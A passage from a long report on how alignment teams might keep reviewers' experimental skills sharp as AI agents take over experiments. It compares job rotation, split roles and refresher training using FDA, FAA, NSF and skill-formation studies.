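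The available figures can't settle the dispute over whether research slows review. The FDA's median review time for biologics applications was 13.8 months in 2001, 12.9 in 2002 and 12.8 in 2003, according to BioWorld. But the 2003 figure leaves out many of the transferred products, so it partly reflects a different set of applications. Speed is also an ambiguous measure of a reviewer, because someone who knows how a test can go wrong may look slow after asking for more data or refusing a first application. To settle the dispute, the FDA would have needed to compare similar applications and count both the months taken and the faults found.

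The transfer showed that some scientists cared a lot about keeping both jobs. Pink Sheet's *CBER/CDER Consolidation Receives McClellan’s Blessing; Tensions Continue* (2002) reported that some planned to leave because of the transfer. The centre's director, Kathryn Zoon, warned of a serious retention problem and then resigned in December, mainly for what she called "a more research-oriented job". She said that running the centre had diverted much of her time from science.

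### What happens when staff are short

Research at the centre has been vulnerable for a long time. From 1992, about $10 million a year of the fees that drug companies pay the FDA funded its research. The Scientist's *Research by FDA Scientists Faces Fiscal Setback* reports that the companies later negotiated an end to this funding, which eliminated dozens of research posts. BioCentury's *Shaky science at FDA* reported a warning that the FDA would have to reassign almost 100 of the centre's researchers to desk jobs. Such a move turns a split role into an ordinary oversight role, and it does no visible damage at first because the applications still get reviewed.

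The latest staffing squeeze began in 2025. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* that the biologics centre lost a net 224 employees in the fiscal year ending that September. Most of the loss came in the final quarter, when staffing fell by 14%, according to BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA*. An analyst Eglovitch quoted estimated that the remaining staff of the biologics and drugs centres would have to be 20% more productive to do the previous year's work.

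Suppose a researcher-reviewer splits her week evenly between research and reviewing, then takes on 20% more reviewing without working extra hours. Reviewing would then fill 60% of her week, and her research time would fall by a fifth. This example is hypothetical because the published staffing totals don't separate researcher-reviewers from other staff. But the centre's immediate priority seems to have been hiring reviewers. In July 2025 its director at the time, Vinay Prasad, told staff that the centre was hiring many people, including "lots of reviewers", according to BioCentury's *CBER hiring ‘many’ reviewers, Prasad says* (2025).

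The centre was still recovering in late 2026. Jensen (2026) reported in *FDA gains ‘continuity’ as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders* that it got a permanent director in September, after almost two years of turnover in the FDA's top ranks. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that in November the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies and was rebuilding its drugs and biologics divisions. The researcher-reviewer model remains official policy, but there seem to be no public figures on how much laboratory time researcher-reviewers still have.

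Alignment teams may face even more pressure than FDA reviewers, because companies can prepare only so many applications, while AI agents can produce reports for as long as somebody pays for the computing. A reviewer who waits until her queue is empty to start her Friday experiment may never start it.

### Officials who were supposed to fly

A split role has to protect more than time. In the early 1980s, more than 1,300 staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) belonged to a programme meant to keep them in practice as pilots, on the grounds that their jobs required it. Each had to fly at least 24 hours in any 180 days, or roughly an hour a week, so flying was a very small part of this split role.

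Most of the pilots didn't fly the required hours. *FAA Can Better Manage The Aircraft It Uses To Keep Pilots Current* (1983), a report by Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, examined a year of flying that ended around the beginning of 1982. It found that 950 of 1,337 pilots (71%) had flown less than 48 hours, including 192 who hadn't flown at all. The records left out private flying, so some may have been in better practice than they appeared. Others who flew enough hours may not have met separate requirements for take-offs and landings.

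FAA officials mainly blamed the budget rather than busy desk jobs. They said the available flying hours went to higher-priority projects, and usually to the pilots working on them.

The auditor's figures suggest that uneven distribution of flying hours mattered more than a shortage of them. The pilots flew 55,971 hours in total, enough for 1,166 of them (87%) to reach the 48-hour minimum, but only 387 did. The 86 pilots at headquarters flew 468 hours more than the whole group needed, yet 60 of them fell short, and ten pilots did about 60% of the flying.

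The FAA also used practice as an excuse for many passenger flights, even though the pilots had already flown enough. In the last three months of 1981, spouses and other unofficial travellers flew on 39 headquarters flights, and the FAA recorded 37 of these as practice.

FAA rules required headquarters pilots who missed the standard for two quarters in a row to leave the programme, barring unusual circumstances such as illness. In 1980 an inspector general found that only 43% of headquarters pilots met the minimum, and blamed an oversized programme and weak enforcement, among other things. The FAA promised to act, but by 1981 the share had fallen to 30%. In 1982 it cut the headquarters group from 86 pilots to 45.

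For an alignment team, the closest equivalent of an aircraft is computing power. A reviewer with a free Friday can't run many experiments if all the processors are busy with urgent projects, and the researchers on those projects will get most of the practice. A team average would hide this imbalance, as it did at FAA headquarters. The team would have to give each reviewer a computing allowance and track who uses it.

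The auditor also asked why the FAA needed so many of these pilots if it could do its work while 71% of them were out of practice. Nobody had measured whether the officials who didn't fly did their main jobs any worse. An alignment team that requires practice hours but never tests its reviewers could not answer the same question.

### Limiting the reviewing or borrowing the reviewers

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search running, split their time between operational work and engineering projects. The company's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* sets a 50% cap on operational work, which includes answering alerts, handling tickets and doing repetitive manual tasks. The cap is meant to reserve the rest of their time for engineering projects, many of which reduce the need for manual work.

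The cap works partly because managers can send some operational work back to the developers who wrote the software when it takes too much time. This also gives the developers a reason to write software that breaks less often. In the surveys described in the book, operational work took about a third of engineers' time on average, though some reported 80%. Google's main aim was to stop manual work from growing along with its services, so its experience doesn't show that the cap preserves anyone's skill.

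An alignment team could cap reviewing at four days a week and return any excess reports to the researchers whose agents produced them. Those researchers would then have to check the reports themselves or run fewer experiments. A cap alone would leave reports unread, but returning them creates a risk that researchers will approve their own work.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, instead borrows people who are already in practice. Many of the programme officers who help decide which proposals to fund are "rotators", scientists on loan from universities. They typically stay for a year or two, and at most four, before going back. At least before the NSF's staff cuts in 2025, they could also spend up to about 50 working days a year on their own research.

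The NSF's rotator program combines a secondment from hands-on work to oversight with a split role that leaves about a fifth of the year for research. Despite its name, it isn't a rotation in the sense used here. The NSF doesn't have to restore rotators' skills, because they arrive with recent experience. But whenever a rotator leaves, the office loses someone who has learned how it works, and the next person has to learn it from the beginning.

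The scheme also depends on universities having plenty of working scientists. Today, alignment teams could borrow experimenters from other teams or institutes. But if scientists across the field hand their experiments over to agents, anyone borrowed may have the same gaps as the reviewers they replace.

### Choosing between them

A split role looks best for a team that can keep its review queue short and guarantee each person some computing power. It gives staff frequent practice and creates no handovers. The FDA and FAA cases suggest that many organisations would struggle to protect that practice time, because skipping one afternoon seems harmless.

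Rotation makes time for experiments easier to protect once a block has begun, because nobody can assign an extra report to a reviewer who has left the queue. But a manager facing a crisis can cancel a whole block, which loses far more practice than missing one Friday of experiments in a split role.

Refresher training takes so few resources that a team could add it to either rotation or split roles. A team that relies on it alone is assuming, perhaps wrongly, that reviewers mostly need to know about failures somebody has already thought to teach.

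The table compares the three options for a team of twelve. Rotation follows the nine-and-three schedule, the split role includes one day of experiments a week, and refresher training is a two-day course once a year.

| | Rotation | Split role | Refresher training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time cost | 25% of reviewing time | 20% | About 1% |
| Protection of practice time | Strong during a block, but managers can postpone the block | Weak without a cap on reviewing and a computing allowance for each person | Strong, because the course is short and has a fixed date |
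| Handovers created | 12 a year | None | None, if people stay in their posts |
| Main way of failing | Skill fades before the next block, or the block never happens | Reviewing and urgent projects use up the time and computing | Skill fades between courses, and the course covers only known faults |

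## What counts as hands-on work when AI agents run experiments

A reviewer who leaves the queue for three months could spend them telling agents what to run and reading their results. This would count as hands-on work on the schedule, but she would be doing much the same job as before. Practice is worthwhile only if it exercises the abilities she needs to judge reports.

### The parts of an experiment

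The table breaks the sycophancy experiment into parts. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured which parts of experimental work make someone a better reviewer.

| Part | Does a reviewer need it? | Does directing agents practise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Somewhat | Yes, people still do most of this |
| Designing controls | Very much | Only if she works out a design before the agent offers one |
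| Writing code | Little, if she can read it | No |
| Debugging | Very much | Rarely, because agents fix most faults themselves |
| Reading raw outputs | Very much | Only if she makes a point of it |
| Interpreting a null result | Very much | Partly, if she questions the agent's explanation |

A block of hands-on work helps staff least with choosing the research question. Bisht and colleagues argue that this choice takes judgement about significance, feasibility and resources, which people exercise before they turn to an AI system. Reviewers already exercise some of this judgement when they argue about which results deserve more computing power.

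A control is a comparison that shows what would have happened without the change under test. The sycophancy experiment lacked a useful one. The researcher could have trained a second copy of the model on 2,000 equally long dialogues in which nobody disagrees with the assistant. That copy's answers would probably have grown longer too, so the length limit would have cut some of them off and its flip rate would have seemed to fall. Since she hadn't trained that copy to hold firm, she would have suspected the measurement. A reviewer who asks for this control can catch the error without knowing about length limits.

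She needs to question code much more than she needs to write it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI-generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm, as the counting program did. A reviewer should think to ask what such a program does with answers that have no final letter, and be able to find the line of code that handles them.

Debugging is harder to classify because people can fix bugs in different ways. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers compared their work with and without AI. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much either way, but with AI they stepped through code line by line much less, read less documentation, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. These are self-reports, but they suggest that someone can fix plenty of bugs during a block without learning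 much about how the experiment works.

A null result takes the most experience to interpret. Suppose the flip rate had gone from 30% to 29%. The idea may be wrong. A fault may be responsible, such as the test loading the untrained model by mistake. Or the improvement may be real but too small to detect, since an experiment with 800 questions could easily miss a three-point gain. Someone who has run a few failed experiments checks for a fault first, perhaps by seeing whether any answers changed. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Today's models may do better, but a reviewer still has to recognize when they miss an anomaly.

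### What overseeing an agent involves

Directing agents is skilled work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they did it. Before an agent started, the developers limited what it could do, wrote standing instructions, drafted a plan with it, and broke the task into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched it work, but they reviewed the result afterwards, and they talked about this review more than any other part.

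The planning would give a reviewer real practice in design. One developer, when the agent's plan keeps missing the point, writes the crucial bit of code himself or herself and leaves the rest to the agent. The reviewing is less promising, because developers cope with the volume by taking four shortcuts:

- They assume the agent did what its plan said.
- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is right.
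- They skim summaries and outputs for anything odd.
- They trust the agent on subjects they don't know.

The cut-off answers could have gone unnoticed through all four. The plan was sound, the counting program would have passed any test that used only complete answers, and the summary showed two bars with no sign of a problem. But skimming works well if people skim the answers themselves. The length limit cut off 15% of them, so someone who opened ten at random would have had about an 80% chance of seeing at least one cut-off answer.

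Some developers supervise agents much more closely than others. One reads and approves every line of code because colleagues make decisions that depend on someone knowing how it works. Others let agents work on prototypes with little supervision. Alignment researchers may adopt the looser approach because they often throw away the code after an experiment, even though other people continue to rely on the conclusion. An engineer interviewed by Anthropic (2025) delegates throwaway research code straight to Claude.

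Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks but still felt distant from the results. One said of agent-written code that "my understanding of it is very surface level", and had spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Agents that work for days at a time probably make this worse.

### The Trio experiment

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help stops people learning from their own work. They recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform and paid each $150. All had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI coding assistants. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

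Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 people to work with AI and 26 to work without it. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two pieces of code, a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Both groups had instructions and web search. The AI group also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that had access to their code and could write the complete solution on request.

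Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code, because syntax mistakes are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either way, the gap is large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance.

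The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The median person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median person with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing errors on its own.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant.

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
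|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, ended by having it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

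People chose these methods themselves, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The groups are also tiny, and the top score comes from two people. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it in, so copying out an agent's program would be a poor way to practise during a block.

The experiment measures how well people learn a new library in about half an hour. It doesn't measure how well they keep an old skill, because none of the participants had any knowledge of Trio to lose. An experienced reviewer, by contrast, already knows a lot about how experiments fail. The result applies most directly to recent hires who have never run an experiment by hand. It also applies to a returning reviewer whose tools changed while she was away.

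Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because agents require even less from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) has since compared the two with 54 computer science students, who each built a small web game. Students were randomly assigned either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so those with the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves.

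The agent users built more accurate games in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on these questions, against 62% for those who accepted them automatically. Even the students who approved changes file by file scored below the chatbot group's average. All the students then had to add features without the agent, and the agent users did only slightly better, although they started from better code. The study measured understanding within minutes of the students finishing, so it provides little evidence of what they would remember in six months.

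### Three kinds of block

A reviewer repeating the sycophancy experiment during her block could work without AI, use AI only for explanations, or direct agents to run it.

A staff member working without AI has to diagnose faults that nobody picked out for her. According to an Anthropic engineer, someone who debugs a hard problem alone reads documents and code that turn out not to matter, but learns how the system works along the way. Much less of this learning happens with Claude, because it goes straight to the problem.

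People working without AI also waste time on problems unrelated to what they need to learn. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, only 60% of the people without AI finished both tasks. Several got stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added hints for the main study. Similarly, a reviewer could lose a week to problems with the company's job-scheduling software and learn little about the experiment itself.

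The more basic objection is that she would be practising a job nobody does any more. Another Anthropic engineer said that people who worry about "getting rusty" assume coding will go back to the old way, and doubted that it would. Colleagues compared the change to the move to high-level programming languages, after which most programmers stopped managing a computer's memory by hand.

The hands-on block is supposed to improve the staff member's judgement, and its output hardly matters. Pilots likewise practise flying by hand without expecting airlines to give up autopilots. One Anthropic employee worried more about losing the ability to supervise Claude than about losing the ability to do the work alone. Supervision is a good reason to practise finding faults that still occur when agents do the work. For example, staff benefit from knowing what it looks like when a length limit cuts off answers,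 because that happens no matter who wrote the code. A missing bracket, however, almost never reaches a finished report. Staff therefore have a reason to diagnose strange measurements unaided, but not to type every line of code.

If she uses AI only for explanations, she can ask what a length limit does or how the training software treats duplicates, but she writes the code and finds the faults herself. In the Trio experiment, the seven people who worked roughly like this scored about as well as the unaided group and were no slower. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people later took a test without AI. Those who had access to an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, and most of it remained a week later. In another set of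 trials, with 1,222 participants who also chose how to use the AI, its help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

It is hard to decide what counts as an explanation. Answering "Why do some answers stop mid-sentence?" would do the diagnosis for her, even though the question sounds like a request for an explanation. In the Trio experiment, having AI do the debugging was associated with the lowest scores and the longest times. A sensible rule would let her ask freely how a tool works, but make her write down her own diagnosis before she asks what is wrong with her experiment.

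Directing agents gives her far more experiments to learn from. If agents cut the time for each experiment from two weeks to two days, she would finish about thirty experiments in three months instead of about six. She would also see how agents go wrong. She has to catch those errors as a reviewer, and she can't learn about them from her own mistakes. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on knowing what the agent tends to get wrong and what it almost always gets right.

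But she could finish thirty experiments and learn very little. In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI systems for scientific research and found that most confine people to supervisory jobs such as setting goals and checking results. In the largest group of systems, people step in only at the start and end. If she spent her block that way, she would still be doing oversight, only with less to review. Counting her finished experiments wouldn't be enough to detect the problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles faster with AI than they later could alone. Those who had asked for help then solved 3.42 items correctly per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though the people who asked may have differed in other ways.

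For a reviewer who once ran her own experiments, the best default seems to be using AI for explanations and leaving routine chores, such as reserving processors, to agents. She could then have agents run the same experiment from scratch and look for the cause of every difference between their result and hers, which would show her how agents fail on a problem she understands well. Nobody has compared these kinds of hands-on blocks among alignment staff, and a fair comparison would have to test reviewers afterwards on reports with planted errors.

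### Whether staff will work without AI

In 2025, METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reported in February that the results had become unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said that doing too much the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

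The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem when it says METR couldn't repeat its study because developers refused to participate. METR collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks, and thinks the problem affected a minority of both. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Employees with a scheduled block would be in a different position, because their manager would have agreed to the slower pace.

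Staff who run experiments without AI work more slowly and produce less. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and O'Reilly reports that they estimated they produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. If that is right, someone who gives up AI for a block loses roughly 30% to 50% of the value of their experiments. The loss could be smaller, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them, or larger, because agents have improved a lot since the spring.

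A few of the engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 occasionally chose to work without Claude on problems they knew it could solve, to keep up their skills. Anthropic didn't say how many did this or how often, and Claude was much less capable then. Worry about losing touch with the work is more common. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents were concerned about losing their understanding of their code. But worry doesn't necessarily change what people do. Balepur and colleagues' students recognised that they understood less when they used the agent, and still preferred it.

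People may also agree to an unaided block and then use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it, and about 25% still did in the next one, after explicit warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. Few alignment teams would want to record their colleagues' screens. Instead of banning AI entirely, Balepur and colleagues gave students a chatbot that couldn't see their code and was instructed to help only with syntax. An alignment team could give people on a block a similar assistant, which would be easier to tolerate than a ban and would make the rule about explanations harder to break by accident.

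## What studies of job rotation in industry measured

Companies began moving staff between jobs on a schedule in the 1940s and 1950s to relieve the monotony of factory work, according to *More Hype Than Substance?* (Mlekus and Maier, 2021). The paper also cites a 2014–15 survey in which more than half of US organisations said they used job rotation. Industry's experience may not show whether rotation would work for an alignment team, because companies usually rotate people to teach them something new, while an alignment team would mainly want to stop them losing something they already know.

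### Broadening and upkeep

A company that sends an engineer to its sales department for a year wants to broaden her experience. She learns how customers think and may become a better manager. Rotation to maintain skills is for someone who can already do the work but might get worse at it, such as a reviewer who ran experiments for five years and hasn't run one since. Companies also rotate staff for other reasons, as when banks move loan officers partly so that a successor might uncover bad loans.

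Broadening someone's skills should produce a measurable gain, but successfully maintaining them may produce no visible change. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of planted errors, spends three months of every year on experiments, and still catches 50% two years later. A simple before-and-after study would show no benefit from rotation. The benefit would appear only in comparison with a similar colleague who kept reviewing full-time and fell to 40%.

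The two aims also call for different schedules. One year may be enough to learn how sales works, but a reviewer might have to keep returning to experiments for as long as she reviews. A single scheme could still serve both aims, since the first block would broaden the experience of a recent hire who has never run an experiment by hand.

Researchers distinguish job rotation from task rotation, though not consistently. Job rotation usually means a move to a different function, department or unit at the same pay and rank. Task rotation means switching between tasks within one job, as when assembly workers swap stations every two hours. The alignment proposal is closer to job rotation, because staff change their main work for months at a time.

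Rotating alignment staff is in one respect more like task rotation than job rotation, since most reviewers already know the work they would be moving to. Mlekus and Maier cite Eriksson and Ortega's argument that task rotation is efficient only when employees have experience of the tasks and need little training. That is encouraging for a team of former experimenters, unless their tools have changed so much that they would have to relearn the work.

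### What a correlation of 0.13 means

Mlekus and Maier pooled the results of 56 studies, covering 284,086 people, in a meta-analysis. They compared people or organisations that rotated more with those that rotated less, and expressed every result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is 0 when two things are unrelated. The table gives the outcomes most relevant here.

| Outcome | Correlation with rotation | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
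|---|---|---|---|
| Labour flexibility | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.55 | 3 |
| Career success | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.51 | 3 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 | 8 |
| Individual performance | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 | 10 |
| Productivity | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.24 | 3 |
| Competence development | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.30 | 4 |
| Speed of product development | 0.17 | −0.09 to 0.42 | 3 |
| Innovativeness | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.30 | 5 |

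A correlation of 0.13 is small. Of two employees picked at random, the one who rotated more would be the better performer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if rotation and performance were unrelated. This assumes that both follow a bell curve. For labour flexibility, which has a correlation of 0.32, the figure is about 60%.

Rotation is associated with 1.7% of the variation in performance, which is the square of the correlation. If half of a company's staff rotated and half didn't, the same correlation would mean a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between the two groups' average performance, roughly a third of the gap in the Trio experiment. An improvement of that size would still be worth having if rotation caused it.

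The last three outcomes in the table are not statistically significant, because their intervals include zero. But the estimate for competence development is the same as the one for individual performance, and its interval is wider partly because it comes from only four studies. So the meta-analysis is consistent with rotation having anything from no effect on learning to a fairly useful one.

### Why the pooled results are weak evidence

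Of the 56 studies, 46 were correlational, meaning the researchers observed who rotated rather than assigning people to rotate. Companies often use job rotation to prepare people for management. If they pick employees who are already doing well, those employees will have better careers whether or not rotation taught them anything. Mlekus and Maier found no significant difference between the results of the correlational studies and those of the ten experiments and quasi-experiments, but with only ten studies spread over so many outcomes, they could easily have missed a real difference.

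The number of participants is also less impressive than it looks, because four studies supply about 87% of them. The largest, *Job rotation and employee performance* (Kampkötter, Harbring and Sliwka, 2018), followed staff in financial services and supplies 64%. Leaving out all four hardly changed the averages, which is reassuring. However, another of the four, with 29,537 participants, used a yes-or-no question about whether people rotated tasks with their colleagues. A "yes" could mean every hour or every year, so it doesn't help in choosing a block or an interval.

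The correlation between job rotation and organisational performance, which includes individual performance and productivity, was 0.18 when researchers relied on people's own ratings and practically zero when they used objective measures such as company data. An alignment team that only asks reviewers whether a block improved their judgement should expect a similar discrepancy between their answers and objective measures.

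For learning and development, a category that includes career success and labour flexibility, the relationship was also much stronger in studies that measured rotation and its outcome at the same time than in those that measured the outcome later. The difference was 0.43, larger than any average in the table, but it comes from ten studies at most, so its exact size means little. The later measurements matter more to an alignment team, because it needs a benefit that lasts for months after the block.

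Mlekus and Maier expected job rotation to do more for learning and organisational performance, and task rotation to do more for people's attitudes to their work. The differences were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant. Organisational performance had a correlation of 0.12 with job rotation and 0.03 with task rotation. For learning and development, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.09. These figures only slightly support a preference for three-month blocks over frequent switching.

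The result for job satisfaction is firmer, because satisfaction is a matter of opinion and can sensibly be measured by asking people. Those who rotate tend to be more satisfied, which suggests that most reviewers wouldn't resent a well-run scheme. However, nobody in the studies had to give up AI tools for a block of time, and some developers dislike that enough to turn down paid work.

### A day and two years at a Japanese bank

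In *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, Staats and Gino (2012) used work records to track performance almost minute by minute as people moved between tasks, which surveys can't do. They studied 111 workers who processed home loan applications at Shinsei Bank between June 2007 and December 2009. The work had seventeen stages, such as typing in an applicant's details, requesting a credit report and approving the loan. The workers completed 598,393 tasks, which took 2.74 minutes on average.

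A computer system assigned each person a stage at the start of the day and moved people when a backlog built up elsewhere. According to the bank, managers did not reserve varied work for their best workers, and Staats and Gino found no sign that some workers consistently got more of it than others. This makes it more likely that variety itself caused any change in speed.

Within a single day, workers were faster if they stuck to one stage. In a worked example, someone who spends the whole day on one stage completes the hundredth task 3.7% faster than average, compared with 2.3% faster for someone who divides the day equally among four stages. The first task after a change of stage took about 9% longer than it otherwise would have, and the second about 6% longer.

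Over many days, workers did better with variety. Experience at one stage made them faster up to about 6,300 tasks, after which they slowed down. Experience at other stages helped offset this. In another worked example, after 10,000 tasks, or about a hundred working days, the worker with experience at four stages is 23% faster than the specialist. Workers also got better at switching. The estimates imply that a change of stage slowed the next task by about 14% for someone who had never switched, but by only 9% after 500 switches.

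Staats and Gino recommend keeping people on one type of task during the day and changing it from day to day. A day at the bank contained about a hundred tasks, and an experimenter who finishes one experiment every two weeks would need almost four years to complete that many, so the recommendation doesn't clearly favor blocks over split roles for experimenters. Staats and Gino suggest that a week might count as a short period when tasks take at least five hours. They give no figure for two-week tasks, and they exclude scientists' and surgeons' work from their theory.

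The reason for the long-run gain is also unclear. Workers may have learned skills at one stage that helped at another, or they may have been less bored. Reviewers would need to run experiments to get the first benefit, but three months of recruiting might relieve their boredom just as well.

The study measured speed because the quality of the work was high and hardly varied. More importantly for maintaining skills, it measured experience by counting all of a worker's earlier tasks, regardless of how long ago they were done. Someone who had done 2,000 credit checks counted as equally experienced whether the last was yesterday or a year ago. The analysis therefore can't show whether workers forgot a stage while they were away from it.

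Gino denies accusations of using fabricated data in other papers. The accusations don't concern the bank study, which used the company's own transaction records, but relying on this study alone would still be unwise.

### Engineers who fixed other people's software

Research on software maintenance, which is closer to alignment work, supports part of the bank result. Narayanan (2007), in *Essays on Operational Productivity and Customer Satisfaction in Offshore Software Projects*, followed 193 engineers who fixed faults in large software systems at an Indian company. The records cover 12,503 bugs and an average of 16 months per engineer, with more than five years for some. The engineers had to work out why unfamiliar code failed, which is also much of what an experimenter does when a result looks odd.

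The study measured the average time an engineer took to resolve a bug. Engineers resolved bugs about 3% faster for each additional module (a part of the software with its own function) they had worked on. But learning a new module took time. The estimates imply that an engineer given a new module three months after joining took about 12% longer to resolve bugs over the following month, while one with three years' experience was hardly slower. Similarly, a former experimenter might settle into a block of hands-on experiments faster than someone who has never run one, even if the tools are new to both.

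Narayanan also asked whether an engineer could have too much variety. To find out, she borrowed an index that economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. It squares the share of an engineer's past repairs in each module and adds up the squares:

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

Here p₁ is the share of an engineer's repairs in the first module, and so on up to pₙ for the last. An engineer who has worked on only one module scores 1. One who has divided the work equally among ten scores 0.1, and one with 70% in one module and 10% in each of three others scores 0.52. Engineers were fastest at a score of about 0.5, and slower when their experience was more scattered or more concentrated.

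Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009), in *A Matter of Balance*, studied data on 88 people and 5,711 maintenance tasks. They too found that people who combined specialisation with some variety were the most productive, and that too much variety could hinder learning.

For an alignment team, this is a reason not to give someone on a block a new kind of experiment every week. She would probably learn more by spending most of her time on one kind, such as tests of sycophancy, with a few others for contrast. The score of 0.5 describes how fast engineers fixed bugs in one company's software, so she couldn't use it as a target. Nobody has shown that the same mixture makes a person better at judging experiments.

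The dissertation also found that the company's training courses had no significant effect on how fast engineers fixed bugs. This is weak evidence against refresher training, because the managers said the courses were generic and mainly introduced engineers to the language of the workplace. A two-day exercise built around a broken experiment would be much more specific.

Like the bank study, the software research covered people who kept doing the same kind of work. An engineer might move from one module to another but still fix bugs, whereas an alignment reviewer may stop debugging altogether for nine months. Neither the total number of modules nor the concentration index accounts for how long ago an engineer last opened a module, so these measures can't show the effect of a nine-month gap.

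### When a machine takes over part of the job

*Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers that comes closer to what is happening to alignment staff, although the work is very different. Cashiers normally scan the shopping and collect the payment. The researchers rotated them between this job and one in which payment was automated. Cashiers scanned faster when they no longer had to take payments, which the researchers attribute to being able to put more effort into scanning.

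This is a point against rotating alignment staff. If agents run the experiments, people who only review might work faster or more carefully because they can concentrate on one job, and rotation would interrupt that concentration. However, a cashier can scan groceries without being good at taking payments, whereas a reviewer may need to know how experiments fail in order to judge a report. The cashier experiment was about effort and speed, so it doesn't show whether people keep a skill after a machine takes it over.

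### The missing measurement

The 18 outcomes in Mlekus and Maier's meta-analysis do not include whether workers keep up an earlier skill. Labour flexibility comes closest, because a company can move flexible staff to wherever it needs them, including back to an old job. But staff who are available for an old job may no longer be good at it. For example, a reviewer might be willing to replace an experimenter who resigns, but take two months to become useful.

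More recent research has mostly been about other questions. *Is there evidence that job rotation can increase physical exposure variability?* (Jackson, Mathiassen and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of whether rotation varies the physical strain on workers. *Assessing the efficacy of a job rotation* (2023) describes a planned study that follows laundry workers over time. It covers production quality as well as health, but it focuses on the physical and psychological demands of the work.

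Two studies from 2026 looked at a more skilled job, nursing. *Impact of a Mandatory Two-Year Job Rotation System on Turnover Intention* measured whether nurses in a compulsory scheme at a medical centre in Taiwan intended to leave. Alzamel, Jallad and colleagues (2026), in *The Mediating Role of Job Rotation*, surveyed 395 nurses in Jordanian government hospitals about rotation, leadership and clinical decision-making. Decision-making is fairly close to what an alignment team cares about. But both studies collected data at a single point in time, so they can't show whether rotation improved anyone's judgement or preserved a skill that would otherwise have faded.

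An employer with good records could check whether skills fade without running a trial. Shinsei's system logged every task, so an analyst could compare workers who returned to credit checks after two months on other stages with equally experienced colleagues who had done credit checks throughout. If the returning workers were slower, the analyst could count how many tasks they needed to catch up and see whether longer absences made the slowdown worse. An AI company could try something similar with its logs of who ran which experiments, provided it also tested how well those people spotted errors. Medical researchers have already made this kind of comparison with surgeons, whose hospitals record the date and outcome of each operation.

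## How often hands-on periods must recur

Under the nine-and-three schedule, a reviewer goes nine months without running an experiment. That interval is only an example and could be badly wrong. If her skill fades in three months, she spends most of the interval judging reports without it, and if it lasts two years, the organisation takes her off reviewing more often than necessary. Researchers have looked for the effects of gaps in practice among surgeons, hospital physicians, paramedics and pilots. These people were doing the job themselves rather than judging someone else's work, so their intervals are a rough guide for reviewers.

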